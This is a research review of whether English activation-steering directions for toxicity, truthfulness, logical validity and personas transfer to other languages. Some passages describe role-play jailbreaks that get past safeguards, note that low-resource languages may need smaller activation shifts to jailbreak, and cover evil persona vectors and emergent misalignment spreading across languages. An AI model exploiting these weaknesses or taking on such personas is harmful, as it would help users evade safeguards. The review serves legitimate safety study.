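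The correlation between retrieval accuracy and the percentage fall in toxicity was 0.73 on mGPT, 0.78 on Llama 2, 0.66 on the larger BLOOM model and 0.59 on the smaller one. Retrieval accuracy therefore accounts for about 35% to 61% of the variation between languages in how much toxicity fell. These estimates are rough because they come from so few languages. A measured correlation of 0.73, for example, is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9.

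The correlation doesn't show why some languages match English better. Of the 17 languages tested on mGPT, Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the least training text, and most of them are also very different from English. But Czech uses the Latin alphabet and is distantly related to English, and it still improved little, which points to the amount of training text as the reason.

Neplenbroek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. On every model except the Aya ones, a language's share of Common Crawl correlated moderately with the reduction in toxicity (an absolute correlation of 0.4 to 0.6). Language family, geography and syntax had no significant correlation with the reduction. Similarity between sentence representations predicted the reduction only on Gemma 2 9B and its base version, and on Aya Expanse, greater similarity went with a smaller reduction.

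The newer result challenges the earlier one less than it seems to, because it uses average cosine similarity instead of retrieval accuracy. If a model gives all sentences similar activations, average similarity will be high even when translations are no closer to each other than unrelated sentences, but retrieval accuracy will be low. The newer result does show that the predictor may depend on the model and on how researchers measure similarity.

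English tuning will presumably help less in low-resource languages, but this hasn't been tested, because all 17 languages have a moderate or large amount of training text. Retrieval accuracy predicted the effect of tuning the weights, but nobody has checked whether it also predicts the effect of changing the neurons' activations. If it does, it would be a convenient measure, because it requires only translated sentences and no toxicity classifier.

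The kind of toxicity probably matters as well. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) tested how well hate-speech detectors trained in one language work in another, across 14 languages. Detection of explicit hate transferred well even between distant languages, but hate that depends on culture and context remained difficult to detect. If the same is true of steering, an English vector might suppress swear words in Hindi but not insults that rely on caste.

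### Measuring toxicity across languages

Li and colleagues chose their 17 languages because Perspective API supports them. RTP-LX has prompts in 28 languages, so the other 11 had test prompts but no Perspective API scores. The languages where transfer is most doubtful are therefore largely missing from the evidence.

Scores also differ between the supported languages. *From One to Many* (2024) translated 50 toxic English sentences into five languages and scored every version. The average was higher in German and Portuguese, and 34 of the 50 sentences scored higher in Portuguese than in English. *Toxic Bias* (2023) also reports higher scores for German, using tweets and Wikipedia summaries.

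Comparing each language with its own starting score removes only part of this bias. Suppose steering lowers the true toxicity of a model's German by 80%, from 0.15 to 0.03, but the classifier adds 0.10 to the score of every German text. The measured toxicity would fall by only 48%, from 0.25 to 0.13, and steering would appear less effective in German than it is. Such errors could also distort the correlation with retrieval accuracy.

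Dan and colleagues warn that classifiers can miss slang in low-resource languages and wrongly flag harmless dialect. If a classifier mainly recognises direct equivalents of English swear words, it will give a good score to an English vector that removes those words but not local insults. Translating the output into English before scoring it would cover more languages, but translation can hide or introduce toxicity.

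The 2024 results were measured with Perspective API, which will stay in service only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Anyone who tests an English toxicity vector after that will need a different classifier, and will have to rescore both unsteered and steered text with it before comparing the results with those from 2024.

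## Do directions for truthfulness and valid reasoning transfer?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an English truthfulness vector makes a model's answers in another language more truthful. The nearest evidence is indirect. Probes can often separate true statements from false ones in other languages, and steering based on English syllogisms makes models better at judging arguments in German or Chinese.

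### What a truthfulness direction captures

A truthfulness direction runs from a model's activations on false statements to its activations on true ones. Researchers often compute it from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), for example, joins each question to a correct answer and to an incorrect one, then takes the steering vector from the contrast between the two sets of question-answer pairs.

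That contrast can capture more than whether a statement is true. Classifiers trained on plain statements such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany" fail on negated ones such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". *Truth is Universal* (Bürger et al., 2024) explains this with two directions. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated, while the other also separates them but points the opposite way for negated statements.

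For example, suppose true and false plain statements sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and true and false negated statements sit at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The difference in means for the plain statements is (2, 2). Both negated statements have a component of zero along that direction, so it doesn't separate the true one from the false one. Only the first coordinate separates true from false for both types. When Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on both types of statement, it distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

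Negation seems to transfer well, though whether a sentence is negated doesn't determine whether it is true. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a single direction computed from English switched examples between affirmative and negative in English and the three other languages tested. Success rates were 48% to 100% for addition and 77% to 99% for removal.

Even if a probe detects true statements accurately in Arabic, adding the same vector may not make the model's Arabic answers more truthful.

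### Recognising true statements

*Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate probe for each of 16 languages on statements about which country a city is in. The researchers used Google Translate to translate 1,496 English statements into the other 15 languages. On Gemma 7B, accuracy was 99% in English, German, French, Spanish and Indonesian, 76% in Chinese and Hindi, and 54% in Oriya.

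Some of the lowest scores are suspicious. On Qwen 7B, the Tamil probe was right on only 39% of about 300 test statements, too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be bad luck. The probe may have learned city names instead of truth. If a training statement correctly places Chennai in India, a probe that associates Chennai with "true" will misjudge a test statement that places it in Peru. Each probe was also trained and tested in the same language, so the experiment doesn't show whether an English probe would work in Tamil.

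Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, found a strong truth signal in Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. They asked eight models to judge 1,500 claims in each of these languages and in English, and measured how often a random true claim received a higher score than a random false one, where guessing would give 0.5. The models' own verdicts averaged 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages, while probes trained in each language averaged 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the others. The largest gap between verdicts and probes was in Arabic on Llama 3.2 3B, where the model's verdicts scored 0.523 and the probe scored 0.871.

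So the small Llama model had information about which Arabic claims were true but didn't use it in its answers. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the signal points in a different direction in Arabic from the one that the model's output relies on. To correct this, they changed the activations at up to three layers:

x' = (x − m)R + m_en

Here m and m_en are the average activations in the target language and in English. R is a rotation fitted to align the activations on a translated claim with those on the English original. The correction closed 75% of the gap between English and the other languages and raised the Arabic score on the small Llama model to 0.841.

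If the direction for truth is rotated in this way, adding an English truthfulness vector in Arabic would push true and false claims equally towards the verdict "true", without helping the model tell them apart. But the problem may be confined to weaker models. On Qwen2.5 32B, the gap between English and the other languages was only 0.006 before any correction.

Ahmad and colleagues earlier tried one steering vector for each language, but dropped these vectors after they failed a control on four of six models. The vectors represented language rather than truth, so their failure isn't evidence about truthfulness steering. The claims are also narrower than the mix of news and encyclopaedic facts the paper describes. The listed templates cover only encyclopaedic relations, and 73% of the claims concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages.

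### TruthfulQA in other languages

Testing truthfulness steering directly in other languages would not require a new dataset. *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024) provides TruthfulQA in eight languages besides English, including Thai and Arabic, with translations checked by native speakers. In *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues had professionals translate TruthfulQA into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque.

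Their results show how truthful models are without steering. Human raters judged the answers to the same 100 questions in each language, and a judge model scored the answers to the full set of questions. The table also includes a common multiple-choice score, which is the total probability a model assigns to the listed true answers divided by the total it assigns to all the listed answers. All figures are percentages, and the averages cover six instruction-tuned models.

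| Measure | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, Gemma 2 27B | 73 | 73 | 71 | 72 | 62 |
| Human raters, Llama 3 8B | 67 | 61 | 63 | 51 | 34 |
| Judge model, average | 76.5 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |
| Multiple choice, average | 57.7 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 51.7 |

Most of the differences between languages don't show up in the multiple-choice score. Galician scores slightly higher than English on multiple choice, but 9 points lower when a judge model grades the answers. The judge model's scores also matched the human ratings much more closely than the multiple-choice scores did. A researcher who tested a steering vector only with multiple choice could miss a real effect in Galician, or report one that doesn't appear in the answers the model writes.

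Evasive answers cause a different error by inflating truthfulness scores, because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful. The base version of Llama 3 70B (without instruction tuning) answered 36% of the questions truthfully in English and 58% in Spanish, but 98% of its English answers were informative, compared with 67% of its Spanish ones. A steering vector that only made a model more evasive would also raise its truthfulness score, so a test should report both truthfulness and informativeness.

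Translation also leaves the questions centred on the United States. One is about what it is illegal to do to a flag there, and the correct answer is that no such law exists. Calvo Figueras and colleagues found that models handled universal questions better across languages than questions tied to a place or time.

### Judging arguments in other languages

The evidence on steering for logic is more direct. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. For example, if everything with fins lives in the desert, and dolphins have fins, then dolphins live in the desert. This argument is valid, though its conclusion is absurd. Models, like people, tend to reject such arguments and to accept invalid ones with believable conclusions.

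Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether steering built from English syllogisms reduces this tendency in nine other languages. Their simplest method has three steps:

1. Average the model's activations on English syllogisms that it judged correctly, separately for valid and invalid ones.
2. Train a probe on English activations to predict whether a syllogism is valid.
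3. For each new syllogism, in any language, let the probe choose "valid" or "invalid", and move the activations towards the English average for that class.

In the notation used earlier, with c for the chosen average, the last step is

x' = x + α(c − x)

The table shows the percentage of syllogisms that three of the models judged correctly before and after steering. Guessing would give 50%.

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
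|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78 → 97 | 64 → 92 | 59 → 87 |
| German | 64 → 90 | 61 → 81 | 57 → 86 |
| French | 67 → 90 | 63 → 86 | 58 → 88 |
| Russian | 62 → 84 | 59 → 74 | 60 → 82 |
| Chinese | 66 → 89 | 59 → 74 | 55 → 82 |
| Bengali | 64 → 78 | 61 → 57 | 59 → 70 |
| Telugu | 71 → 73 | 59 → 50 | 63 → 74 |
| Swahili | 63 → 68 | 56 → 63 | 53 → 66 |

These gains are large in the high-resource languages, but much of the improvement comes from the probe. Maraia and colleagues set α to 1, which reduces the formula to x' = c. Steering then replaces the model's activation with the average for the class the probe predicts, in effect giving the model the probe's answer. When the probe was right, the four main models answered correctly 97% to 100% of the time in languages other than English. The probe was right 81% to 92% of the time in those languages, and Maraia and colleagues acknowledge that this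 limits the method's accuracy.

The English averages for "valid" and "invalid" act as signals for those answers in other languages, and a probe trained only on English can often identify a valid argument in German. It is much less clear whether steering improves the model's own reasoning.

Qwen also became less biased toward believable conclusions. The paper measures this bias with the content effect, which averages several gaps in accuracy between groups of syllogisms that differ in plausibility or validity. Its figures imply that the effect fell from about 36 points to 3 in German and from 35 to 9 in Swahili. But Swahili accuracy rose by only 5 points, so the model became less biased without becoming much better at logic.

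On Mistral, steering failed completely in Telugu. Accuracy fell to 50% and the content effect rose to about 50 points, the same scores a model would get by giving every syllogism the same verdict. The English probe probably put nearly all the Telugu arguments in one class.

Steering hardly affected fluency. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by about 2%, but that test left out Bengali, Telugu and Swahili.

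### Learned abstraction

In a February 2026 follow-up, *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues replaced the separate probe and the fixed averages with small networks called Abstractors. They trained these networks on pairs of English syllogisms. One syllogism in each pair has ordinary content, such as flowers and water, and the other has the same form with letters in place of the nouns. An Abstractor uses the model's activations on the first syllogism to predict its activations on the second. The method then blends this prediction into the model's activations.

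The Abstractors were trained only on English. The table shows average scores for six models. The score is accuracy multiplied by 1 minus the gap in accuracy between syllogisms whose believability matches their validity and those where the two conflict.

| Languages | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| English | 58.1 | 97.0 |
| French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese | 47.8 | 85.6 |
| Bengali, Swahili, Telugu | 52.0 | 68.4 |

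This is good evidence that a transformation learned from English works in languages it wasn't trained on, although it isn't a steering vector in the usual sense, because the change depends on the input. The networks probably do more than remove content. Qwen2.5 7B judged 83% of the purely abstract English syllogisms correctly, and with steering its accuracy on ordinary ones was about 15% higher than that. Removing content can't explain why the model did better on ordinary syllogisms than on ones that had no content to begin with. The networks were trained to aim for abstract examples with the right validity, so they must also be supplying part of the answer.

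Maraia and colleagues also trained ordinary validity probes on English and tested them in the other languages. Accuracy fell slightly in high-resource languages and sharply in low-resource ones, but a few examples in the target language restored most of the lost accuracy.

### Why logic doesn't settle the question for facts

Steering for validity can reduce factual accuracy. When Maraia and colleagues tested the Abstractors on a multilingual version of the MMLU exam, scores fell more in factual subjects such as geography, biology and world history than in reasoning subjects such as formal logic. They had expected this because the method suppresses content. To accept the argument about dolphins, a model has to disregard facts about dolphins, whereas a truthfulness vector should make it use them.

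A syllogism also contains everything a model needs to judge it, whereas to answer a factual question the model must have learned the answer and be able to retrieve it in the language of the question. Models often fail at this in one language and succeed in another. *SWORD* (2026) tested models on the same true and distorted facts in eight languages and found inconsistent verdicts. On matched questions in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), all three models gave false answers far more often in Hindi and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, than in English.

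Ahmad and colleagues estimate that slightly more than half of the gap between English and other languages comes from a weaker truth signal in the activations, and the rest from models failing to use the signal they have. A steering vector might help with the second problem, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. For example, the base models that Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested all answered in Basque that an earthworm cut in half becomes two earthworms. If a model gets that question right in English, an English truthfulness vector might help it in Basque. If the model gets it wrong in English too, the vector's failure to correct the Basque answer would not show whether the vector transfers. Researchers who run the missing test should therefore report results separately for questions the model gets right in English and questions it gets wrong in both languages.

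## Do persona directions transfer?

English persona directions can steer a model in other languages, although most of the evidence concerns a single direction, the Assistant Axis. This direction separates how a chat model behaves as an ordinary assistant from how it behaves when playing a character. When Yoo and colleagues computed the axis for each of 31 languages, the results differed a good deal. But in a test in nine languages, the English axis reduced harmful answers almost as much as each language's own axis.

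### How researchers compute a persona vector

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for chat models in 2025. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to follow four traits (evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour) through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model.

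The method needs two instructions, one that calls for the trait and one that calls for its opposite. The model answers the same questions under each instruction. For example, when asked what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, the evil persona recommends keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and researchers keep only the answers that pass on both. They then average the activations over the tokens of each answer and compute the difference in means between the two sets of answers.

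The activations for a persona vector come from text the model writes, whereas those for a refusal vector come from the requests it reads. Researchers therefore need a model that can write coherent Swahili in character to get a persona vector in Swahili. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran into a similar limit at the start of training, when the model's answers were too incoherent or too far out of character to yield any vector.

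They added the steering vector to the activations and set its strength as a fraction of the activations' average length, so a strength of 0.1 moves each activation by a tenth of that average.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to generate the roles and five system prompts (instructions the model receives before the conversation starts) for each one. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role from each model. The researchers used a judge model to find the answers that fully played the role, and they averaged the activations on those answers to get the role's vector.

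The models also answered the same questions as themselves. Subtracting one average from the other gives the axis:

Assistant Axis = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors)

Adding the axis pushes a model towards the assistant pole, and subtracting it pushes towards the role-playing pole. The axis also resembles the direction along which the role vectors vary most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. So the axis reflects a major difference between characters, not just the formula used to compute it.

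The axis matters for safety because many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. In Lu and colleagues' English tests, such prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a jailbreak. Steering towards the assistant pole made harmful answers much rarer, but on some models refusals increased only slightly. In most cases the model still gave a harmless answer to the question, whereas a refusal vector would make it refuse.

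### Extracting the axis in 31 languages

Yoo and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen3-32B in English and 30 other languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol translated each prompt into all 30 languages at once. The smaller sample reduced accuracy only slightly. The new English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, and the axes from two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969.

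Similarity to the English axis at layer 32, halfway through the model, ranged from 0.378 in Swahili to 0.911 in Spanish, with an average of 0.743. The table shows averages by resource level, based on each language's share of Common Crawl. It also includes a second version of the direction. Yoo and colleagues computed this version with the persona-vector method, contrasting the assistant with five roles from the far end of the axis.

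| Average | High-resource (11 languages) | Medium (10) | Low (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to English, Assistant Axis | 0.846 | 0.777 | 0.577 |
| Similarity to English, persona vector | 0.918 | 0.860 | 0.713 |
| Length of the persona vector | 17.5 | 13.1 | 8.9 |
| Answers fully in character | 82.4% | 68.4% | 37.9% |

Both methods rank the languages in the same order of similarity to English, but the exact cosine similarity depends on the method. Low-resource languages come out a good deal closer to English with the persona-vector method.

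The vector's length measures the distance between the model's default state and its role-playing states, which is much smaller in low-resource languages. This wouldn't have weakened the steering test, because Yoo and colleagues rescaled every vector to length 1 before adding it. A developer who added the unscaled vector would unintentionally steer less strongly in low-resource languages.

In low-resource languages, the model's default state is also closer to the role-playing end of the English axis, so thresholds calibrated on English don't fit these languages. A jailbreak may therefore need to shift the model's activations less. When Qwen gave fully harmful answers to a role-playing jailbreak, its activations had moved from the default state by 8.0% of their usual length in high-resource languages and 5.7% in low-resource ones. These averages come from only two high-resource and three low-resource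 languages, and their margins of error overlap.

The same three trends appeared on two other models. The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with a language's share of Common Crawl.

| Measure | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the English axis | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Length of the axis | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Default state's closeness to the assistant pole | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.66 |

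The correlations are much weaker on Llama, but all three are still too strong to be likely by chance.

Leaving out Chinese, which is unusual, the other 29 languages' axes are more similar to one another (0.785 on average) than to the English axis (about 0.75). If each were a degraded copy of the English axis, we would expect them to be closer to English than to one another, so English doesn't appear to be the centre. Part of the closeness between the other languages could come from the translations, though, since one model produced them all.

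Despite their differences, most of the axes seem to have related meanings. Yoo and colleagues examined them with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a direction inside the model makes it more likely to write. They approximated each axis as a combination of word directions. The first word the method chose was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four more. "Recommendations" is a plausible label for an assistant, but "subsidies", the word for Swahili, is harder to connect to one.

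### Could the differences be errors of measurement?

Noise lowers the cosine similarity between two vectors even when they estimate the same direction. Yoo and colleagues therefore ran the extraction twice in Swahili, and the two Swahili axes agreed at 0.886. If English and Swahili shared one true direction, and random noise were the only difference between the estimates, the expected similarity would be

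√(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.93

The measured value was 0.378, so random noise accounts for very little of the gap. A consistent error could still contribute, such as a poor translation that affected both Swahili runs the same way. Native speakers did not check the translations, and the judge model may have been worse at recognising role-play in some languages.

Qwen also stayed in character less often in low-resource languages, which left fewer answers for computing those languages' axes. To test whether this explained the trend, Yoo and colleagues recomputed every axis from all the answers, in character or not. The correlation between an axis's similarity to the English axis and its language's share of Common Crawl remained 0.774.

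Tokenisation is harder to dismiss, because averaging over many word fragments could blur the activations. Tokens per character correlated with similarity to English at −0.875, more strongly than Common Crawl share did. When Yoo and colleagues included both in one regression, both remained significant, with coefficients of similar size (0.49 for share and −0.43 for tokens). Tokenisation may therefore affect the direction of the Assistant Axis about as much as the amount of text does, although it looked like a weak explanation for failures of refusal. Tokenisation had no significant effect on the axis's length once the regression included Common Crawl share.

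Linguistic similarity to English mattered less. Languages whose vocabulary resembles English vocabulary had more similar axes, but this relationship was no longer significant after accounting for each language's share of web text.

Similarity to English also depends on the layer. It rises through the middle layers, and the gap between resource levels narrows later in the model, although low-resource languages remain the least similar throughout. The figure of 0.378 for Swahili, for example, applies only to layer 32 of Qwen3-32B.

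The correlations with Common Crawl don't show what causes the differences, because each language's share of Qwen's training data may be quite different from its share of Common Crawl. Yoo and colleagues suggest that texts in different languages may describe assistants and AI systems differently, and that later training on conversations may favour some languages. The first explanation concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Research on how persona directions form supports the idea that this stage matters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, and Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main axes of character in Gemma before and after it was trained as an assistant.

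### The Chinese exception

Chinese has one of the largest shares of Common Crawl among the languages tested, but its axis had a similarity of 0.621 to the English one, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its average similarity to the other axes was even lower, at 0.509. The Chinese axis was also the longest, at 28.3, compared with 23.2 for English. Low-resource languages tend to have short axes that point away from English, so a lack of data can't explain the length of the Chinese axis.

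Yoo and colleagues think the reason may be that Qwen3 comes from a Chinese company. They cite research in which Qwen3 models refused to answer politically sensitive questions in Chinese, or answered them falsely, even though they had the correct information. Training a model to behave this way might have made its Chinese assistant partly a rule-follower, which would put it further from the characters it plays. There is a hint of this in the Jacobian lens results, where "adherence" is among the words at the assistant pole of the Chinese axis and informal words such as "really" and "funny" are at the other end.

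This explanation is plausible but rests on a few words and on what researchers know about Qwen's behaviour. It can be tested on Gemma and Llama, which American companies made. If it is right, Chinese should look like an ordinary high-resource language on those models. Removing the political examples from Qwen's training would be a more direct test, but only its developer could do that.

### Steering in nine languages

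To see whether these differences affect behaviour, Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B in Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. For each language, they combined 315 harmful requests with a jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral character, and translated both. They then added the native axis, the English axis or a random direction, scaling the strength for each language.

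A judge model rated the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 3. The main measure is the share of answers that scored 3, meaning they gave clear and useful help with the harmful request. This is stricter than a compliance rate because garbled or irrelevant answers don't count.

Without steering, 51.1% of answers were fully harmful. Steering towards the assistant pole at a strength of 0.75 cut this to 22.9%, and steering away from it at a strength of 0.5 raised it to 57.7%. The cut removed 55% of the fully harmful answers, while the rise was only 13% of the largest possible increase.

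The native axis had a slightly larger effect than the English axis in both directions. Steering away from the assistant pole produced harmful assistance 2.1 percentage points more often with the native axis, averaged over the strengths tested. Steering towards the pole produced it less often with the native axis at every strength, but the difference was statistically significant only at a strength of 0.25, where it was 1.8 points.

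For a developer who wants a safeguard, a difference of about two points is small compared with a fall of 28, but not compared with the rise of only 6.6 points from steering away. When steering away, the English axis may have achieved roughly two-thirds of what the native axes did.

Some of the large fall could come from disruption, since damaged text is rarely useful to a criminal. The written results don't rule this out, because they compare only the native and English axes, not the random direction. Disruption can't easily explain the rise in harmful assistance, because broken text would have lowered the score. Although the rise is smaller, it is therefore in one respect cleaner evidence that the axis controls something real in these languages.

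The results are averages over all nine languages, which hides the most interesting cases. The Italian axis is probably close to the English one, as in most high-resource languages, so swapping them should change little. The Swahili axis is very different from the English one. If the whole 2.1-point difference came from Swahili, the gap there would be about 19 points. Steering can't reduce the rate of fully harmful answers in Chinese, because Qwen gave none even without steering. The rate without steering in the other eight languages therefore averaged about 57%.

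Yoo and colleagues tested adding the axes but not removing them, so their results don't show that the model's normal behaviour in other languages depends on the English axis. They also didn't steer English with the Swahili axis, or Thai with the Korean one, so we can't tell whether English is a better source than other languages.

### Why different directions had similar effects

Even the Swahili axis has a substantial part in common with the English one. Their cosine similarity is 0.378, far above the near-zero value for random directions. For the nine languages in the steering test, the average similarity to English is probably around 0.7.

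If only the native axis matters, adding the English axis would have 70% of the effect of adding the native one, because 70% of the English axis's length lies along the native axis. This matches the results for steering away surprisingly well. Losing 30% of a 6.6-point effect would be a drop of 2.0 points, and the measured difference was 2.1. The match could be a coincidence, since 2.1 is an average over several strengths.

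The same calculation fails for steering towards the assistant pole. Losing 30% of a 28-point fall would make a difference of more than 8 points, far more than any significant difference observed. The likely reason is saturation: once a push is strong enough to return the model to its assistant state, pushing harder in the same direction adds little. An English axis at a strength of 0.75 has a component of about 0.5 along a typical native axis, which may already be enough. Consistent with this, the native axis had a significant advantage only at the weaker strength of 0.25.

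The other reason is that cosine similarity treats every part of a vector as equally important. For example, an invented English axis (3, 4, 0) and Swahili axis (3, 0, 4) both have length 5, and their cosine similarity is 9/25 = 0.36, close to the real figure. If only the first number affects whether the model acts as an assistant, adding either vector has the same effect on that behavior. The 4s could reflect accidental differences between the assistant's answers and the characters' answers, such as a formal tone in English or a particular turn of phrase in Swahili.

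In a parallel case within a single model, the earliest persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining. They still steered the finished chat model towards the intended trait, although vectors from later in training generally had stronger effects. A low similarity therefore doesn't rule out steering, but the effect may be weaker.

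If saturation is the main reason, the native axis should do clearly better than the English one in Swahili at low strengths. If the differences between the axes are mostly irrelevant to behaviour, the two should perform about equally at every strength. Separate results for each language would do much to show which explanation is right.

### Vectors for malice and other traits

Vectors for individual traits have been tested much less across languages. According to Yoo and colleagues, *Cross-lingual transfer of evil vectors is directionally asymmetric* (Juann Kim and Minku Kang, 2026) reports that evil persona vectors transfer more effectively from high-resource to low-resource languages than the reverse. Refusal vectors showed a similar imbalance between English and both Bashkir and Tajik. Persona vectors may transfer unevenly partly because the model has to write in character, which Qwen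 often failed to do in low-resource languages.

Traits can also transfer through a model's weights. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on dialogues that showed a high or low level of one of the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion. They subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get a "personality vector", and then combined it with the weights of a Korean version of the same model:

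new weights = original + 0.6 × (Korean − original) + 1.4 × (personality vector)

They assessed the result with a Korean personality questionnaire and report that the traits transferred. This makes it more plausible that a model uses some of the same mechanisms for extraversion in English and Korean. But because the method changes the weights, the finding doesn't show whether an English extraversion vector would steer Korean text.

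### Harmful fine-tuning in English

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tests whether this effect spreads between languages. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a family of multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English datasets, then tested the models in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba.

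Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, but to different degrees. The researchers also found what seems to be a shared direction for misalignment inside the network, and misalignment was strongest in the languages whose internal representations overlapped most with that direction.

There is good reason to connect this with personas. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare models' internal features before and after such fine-tuning. They found that a "toxic persona" feature controlled emergent misalignment more strongly than any other. If English fine-tuning strengthens such a feature, and the model also uses it in Hindi, bad behaviour would spread to Hindi without any fine-tuning on harmful Hindi text.

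This evidence comes from fine-tuning, not steering. Fine-tuning changes the weights and may alter many directions at once, including ones unrelated to personas. The link between overlap and misalignment is also a correlation across only eight languages, and the languages that overlap more may just be the ones the model handles better.

Even fine-tuning on harmless data can affect safety in other languages. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports that the effects varied with both the training language and the test language, and that compliance with adversarial requests rose fourfold in some settings. Some of the bad behaviour in Hausa or Yoruba could therefore come from a general weakening of safeguards rather than from an evil persona learned in English. To separate the two, researchers could test whether adding the shared direction to the original Tiny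 Aya model makes its Hausa answers worse, and whether removing it from the fine-tuned model makes them better.

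## Why can one direction act in many languages?

The most likely explanation is that a language model does much of its processing in a form that several languages share. Early layers convert the input language into this form, middle layers work with the meaning, and late layers turn the result into words of the output language. Researchers usually add steering vectors around the middle layers, so a vector computed from English can change the meaning before the late layers put it into Spanish or Thai.

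Good evidence supports this outline, but researchers agree less about whether the shared form is close to English or neutral between languages.

### The semantic hub

Wu and colleagues call the shared form a "semantic hub", after a theory in neuroscience that one brain region combines information from different senses. They compared models' activations on 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. In all the models they tested, a sentence's activations were more similar to those of its translation than to those of unrelated sentences, and the gap was widest in the middle layers.

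A simplified picture shows why this would let steering vectors transfer. Suppose that an activation is roughly the sum of two parts:

activation ≈ meaning + language

The difference in means between harmful and harmless English requests is then

(harmful + English) − (harmless + English) = harmful − harmless

The English part cancels, leaving only a difference in meaning. Adding this difference to the activations on a Thai request would change the meaning part but not the Thai part, so the model would refuse in Thai.

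Real activations fit this picture only roughly. Schut and colleagues tested it with facts about capital cities, blending a model's activations on the same fact in two languages, such as English and Dutch, in varying proportions. Accuracy generally stayed between the levels for the two languages, as expected if activations are such a sum. But their steering vectors for the same word in different languages kept a component specific to the source language, so the cancellation is incomplete.

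Similar activations don't prove that a model uses the hub, so Wu and colleagues also intervened in it. In one experiment, Llama models completed sums such as "4=1+", where the next token should be 3. They added a vector computed from sums written in English words, intended to lower the 3 to a 2. If the vector changed the model's calculation and not just one token, the model should then add another 1 to correct the total, giving "4=1+2+1". At the best steering strength, this happened in more than 90% of cases, even though the text being steered contained no English.

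### Looking for English in the middle layers

The case for a shared form close to English rests mainly on a tool called the logit lens. After the last layer, a model multiplies the activation by a matrix W, which gives every token a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to the activation x at an earlier layer:

probabilities = softmax(W · norm(x))

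Here norm is the rescaling the model usually applies before this step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The result shows which token would be most probable if the model stopped at that layer.

Schut and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B continue a French sentence about a boat, and it wrote about the calm water of a lake and the sun. In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French ones. Grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not appear in English first.

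Schut and colleagues then had four models write 720 sentences each and counted how many words had an English equivalent in the decoded layers. In Mandarin, the share was 41% on Aya 23 35B, 55% on Llama 3.1 70B, 69% on Mixtral 8x22B and 71% on Gemma 2 27B. Mandarin is the clearest case because it shares no spellings with English. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages and Gemma's trained it mainly on English, so broader training may reduce how often English words appear in these layers. Schut and colleagues see these English words, like the success of their English topic vectors, as a sign that the models' representation space is close to English.

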